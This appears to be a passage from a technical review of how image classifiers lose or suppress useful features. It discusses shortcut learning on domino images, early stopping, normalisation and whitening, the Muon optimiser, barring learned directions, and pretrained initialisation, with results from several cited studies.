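This supports a compromise. The features that changed most were best for the original classes but not for new ones. The laziest networks, whose features were closest to random, also did worse on the new classes than networks whose features had changed moderately. If an inverse factor of 1 means an unscaled output, ordinary training may already change features more than is best for new classes.

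Chou and colleagues also studied the cloud formed by each CIFAR-100 class's features. In VGG-11, the drop came with clouds that were wider relative to their centres' distance from zero. In ResNet-18, the clouds varied in more directions. The paper's main measure of separability is how well the clouds can be told apart after a random projection into fewer dimensions. As with the random directions discussed earlier, this measure would fall whether the useful features had faded or vanished.

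A theorem in the same paper gives one reason why lazy training lowers ordinary accuracy. It concerns a two-layer network with a fixed random readout, whose hidden layer is trained for a single gradient step. When the network, the input dimension and the number of examples grow together, test accuracy increases with the size of that step. The step moves the features towards the direction that determines the label, so a network whose features barely move gets little of this gain.

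### Earlier stopping

Stopping the domino run at epoch 64 instead of 256 would have kept the penalised probe's accuracy about eight points higher. It would not have helped the unpenalised probe, which lost no accuracy. Early stopping is therefore most useful when there are too few labelled examples to train a probe without a penalty.

It is also hard to know when to stop training. A network can classify matched domino images almost perfectly within a few epochs, so its accuracy on them doesn't reveal a later decline. Detecting that decline would require labelled images with mismatched digits, which might be more useful as training data.

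Stopping partway through a planned run also ends training before the learning rate has finished falling. At epoch 64 of the domino run, it was still about 86% of its peak. Networks often gain much of their final accuracy as the learning rate falls, so the saved network could be worse at its original task than one trained on a shorter schedule. A fair test would compare complete runs of different lengths.

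Before the domino experiment, researchers had already seen transfer accuracy rise and then fall. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, and saved it at different epochs. They then fine-tuned each saved network to recognise 200 kinds of birds. Bird accuracy rose sharply with the first epochs of food training and then declined, while food accuracy kept improving. They plot these curves but don't say how large the decline was.

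In *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with frozen features. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and, at each epoch, fitted new classifiers for two other small-image datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10. These classifiers mostly performed best with features from the middle of training and clearly worse with features from the end. Meanwhile, the features became steadily better at grouping CIFAR-100 test images by class.

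Neither result necessarily involves random features. In both cases, training first made the network much more useful for the new task, so the features that later declined could be ones it had learned during training. Neither study built a perfect shortcut into its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network learns general features first and then fits details and noise specific to the food pictures. They also retrained every layer for the bird task, so a frozen feature becoming too small for a readout to use can't fully explain the problem.

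Cui and colleagues blame *over-compression*, meaning that the network discards information it doesn't need to predict its training labels. By their estimates, the features' information about the pictures fell late in training. On the new data sets, information about the labels fell too. But such estimates may not distinguish features that have been lost from features that have only shrunk. As they point out, a deterministic network adds no randomness, so the information its features hold about the input equals the features' entropy. For continuous features, entropy depends on scale. Halving a feature lowers its entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69, even though no information is lost.

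They advise against early stopping because it lowers accuracy on the original task. Instead they add a loss that keeps the features of different pictures distinct. In the second stage of their method, the loss for picture j is

−ln[exp(tⱼ·bⱼ) / Σₖ exp(tⱼ·bₖ)]

Here tⱼ is the vector of features that the current network computes for picture j, and bₖ is the vector that a saved, earlier version computed for picture k. All the vectors are scaled to length 1. The loss is low when a picture's current features match its own saved features better than they match those of other pictures.

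They tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with and without stronger random changes to the training pictures. The last two columns give the accuracy of a new readout on frozen features:

| Training | ImageNet | 200 kinds of birds | Types of aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 62.5% | 27.8% |
| Added loss | 76.4% | 63.7% | 28.2% |
| Stronger changes to pictures | 76.8% | 64.8% | 31.2% |
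| Both | 77.2% | 66.1% | 32.1% |

Every change improved accuracy on the new tasks without lowering it on ImageNet. The trade-off therefore depends partly on what the network must distinguish to do well on the loss and the training pictures, and long training does not make it inevitable. Using the untrained network as the saved version in the same loss could also test whether random features are worth keeping.

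These studies used small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about the long pretraining of today's language models.

### Normalising the features

Tsoy and Konstantinov propose extra normalisation layers because simplicity bias makes simple features disproportionately large. They note that such layers have already helped networks adapt to new tasks from a few examples, but they didn't test the layers on domino images.

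Whether a normalisation layer helps depends on what it divides by. Layer normalisation divides all the features of one picture by the same number, so a photograph feature that is a hundredth the size of the digit feature stays that way. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, so, like standardising, it can't strengthen a weak photograph signal relative to a strong digit signal in the same unit. ResNet-18 already normalises after every convolution, but the domino network still showed both simplicity bias and the late drop. Whitening suits the problem better because it can separate such mixed signals.

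Rescaling a feature cannot improve its signal-to-noise ratio. Let p be +1 for a car and −1 for a truck, and suppose a network outputs 0.01p plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Dividing by the feature's typical size gives about p plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is nearly perfect and easy for a penalised readout to use. If the original noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 instead, dividing gives about 0.45p plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.89. The feature's sign then matches p only 69% of the time, the same as before rescaling.

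Whitening also enlarges useless directions. Keeping only the 50 largest components would limit the harm. With 1,000 labelled examples, an unpenalised least-squares fit would then add about 5% to the noise in its predictions instead of doubling it. But it would miss any photograph signal outside those components. Whitening is therefore most promising when labels are plentiful or the experimenter can identify the useful directions on held-out data.

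Rescaling a trained network's features does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, because the engineer can keep the original readout for them. Adding normalisation layers before training is riskier, since they change what the network learns.

### Normalising the updates

The optimiser Muon applies a similar idea to the weight updates. The update to a weight matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength. Ordinary gradient descent keeps these strengths, so the strongest directions grow fastest. Muon makes all the strengths approximately equal.

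Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, worked out the effect in a two-layer network without ReLUs. Let s be the final size of one component of the solution and σ its current size. Under gradient descent from small, balanced weights,

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

Under a simplified version of Muon, σ is the smaller of t² and s. If a strong component with s = 4 and a weak one with s = 1 both start at 0.0001 under gradient descent, the weak one has reached only 0.14% of its final size when the strong one is half learned. With simplified Muon, the weak component is fully learned by the time the strong one is half learned. Simplified Muon therefore removes the unequal growth that Tsoy and Konstantinov describe, at least in this simple network.

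Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with one added pixel, whose position also identified the class. To find out which cue the network used, they tested it on digits without the pixel and with the pixel in the wrong place. On digits without the pixel, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon if the pixel had been faint during training, but Muon did better if it had been bright.

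Simplicity bias can protect a network from a shortcut that is weaker than the real cue. SGD learns the stronger cue first, so if that cue is the digit, the network relies less on the shortcut pixel. Muon learns both cues together, which helps only when the shortcut would otherwise dominate.

Linear probes could read both the digit and the pixel from the last hidden layer throughout training with either optimiser, so forgetting does not explain this difference. Accuracy on the digits alone fell late in training because the pixel gained more influence over the output. Stopping earlier would therefore have helped the unchanged classifier.

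Muon can also generalise worse than SGD. In one test, Dragutinović and colleagues gave a network seven input sources and seven outputs. The same rule applied to all 49 input-output combinations, but they trained the network on only 14. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly, but only SGD learned to apply the rule to the other 35, while simplified Muon memorised the 14. In another test, small transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. Only SGD generalised to a step size that was missing from training.

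The transformer result is fragile. SGD lost its advantage when the researchers changed the loss, when they added more layers, and when they added layer normalisation, although in the last test they also lowered SGD's learning rate. SGD's useful bias may depend on the original architecture, which is a reason to be cautious about adding normalisation layers.

Muon can also amplify noise, much as whitening does. Once a network has learned a component, the gradient in that direction is mostly noise. Muon still rescales it to a full-sized step, which made the weights oscillate in simulations, even with momentum.

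Yunis found that networks trained with Muon still ignored the photographs in domino images, although by this account Muon should help there because the digit is a very strong shortcut. A likely reason is that Muon evens out the growth of signals already present in the gradient, but the network must first build the features that tell cars from trucks over several layers.

### Barring the directions of the shortcut

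Yunis did get a network to use the photographs, by training it repeatedly and barring it each time from the directions it had used before. After each round, the procedure finds the three input directions to which each weight matrix responds most strongly and adds them to a list V. It then resets the weights to new starting values and changes every later gradient to

∇W′ = ∇W(I − VVᵀ)

The matrix I − VVᵀ removes the part of the gradient that lies along the listed directions. The procedure also removes this part from the weights, so the new network can't respond to those directions. It needs no labels for the digits or photographs and no examples in which they disagree.

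In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were detectors for the two digits. In later rounds the network relied on finer details of the digits, and eventually on the photographs. By the late rounds, swapping the photographs between classes raised the error rate above 60%, while swapping the digits gave an error rate below 50%, down from nearly 100%.

The network fitted its training images almost perfectly in every round, but its validation error on ordinary images rose as it came to depend on the photographs. This rise is hard to avoid, because the digit is a more reliable cue than the photograph as long as the shortcut holds. An engineer could keep the first network for ordinary images and use a later one where the digits may be misleading.

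The networks' use of the photographs changed much more than what a probe could read from their middle layers. Probes told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early networks and 69.3% (±3.9 points) in late ones. The method may have changed the outputs more than it enriched the features. It also doesn't preserve random features, since every round starts from new weights.

The method gave almost no benefit in larger networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18s on small ImageNet pictures and fitted probes to classify CIFAR-100:

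| Features given to the probe | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Several ordinary networks combined | 29.8% |
| Several networks, with earlier directions barred | 30.4% |
| Several networks, with a penalty for similar features | 35.7% |

Barring directions probably failed here because a network can compute nearly the same features using different weights. Yunis therefore penalised similarity between the features themselves, measured by CKA. This worked much better, but it requires training and running several networks.

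The gain in image classifiers did not carry over to language models. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Combining ordinary models gave a loss of 7.68, compared with 7.69 for models trained with the similarity penalty. Several variations of the penalty did no better.

### Starting from useful features

Another approach is to start with weights that already compute the feature we want to keep. Shah and colleagues' mixing experiment shows that a network can still stop using such a feature, although a refitted probe might have found the feature.

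The evidence is more encouraging for pretrained image networks. Liu and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights stayed close to those weights, even when the new pictures were quite different, while networks trained from scratch on the same data ended far from their initial weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, it is less likely to remove useful features. This fits the earlier finding that refitting works much better on Waterbirds when training starts from pretrained weights.

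This usually improves ordinary accuracy, particularly when the new data set is small, but freezing the pretrained features can lower it. When Liu and colleagues trained only a new readout on an ImageNet network, its error on the bird data set was 35.1%, compared with 21.0% when they fine-tuned every layer. On a set of car pictures, fine-tuning reduced the error from 24.2% to 14.0%. Freezing the network to prevent forgetting may therefore reduce accuracy more than forgetting would.

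The pretraining task must also require the features that the new task needs. Liu and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to recognise the objects in a set of photographs, and another to report the colour of the upper part of the same photographs. They then fine-tuned both to recognise office objects. The first did much better than a network trained from scratch, while the second did no better than that network.
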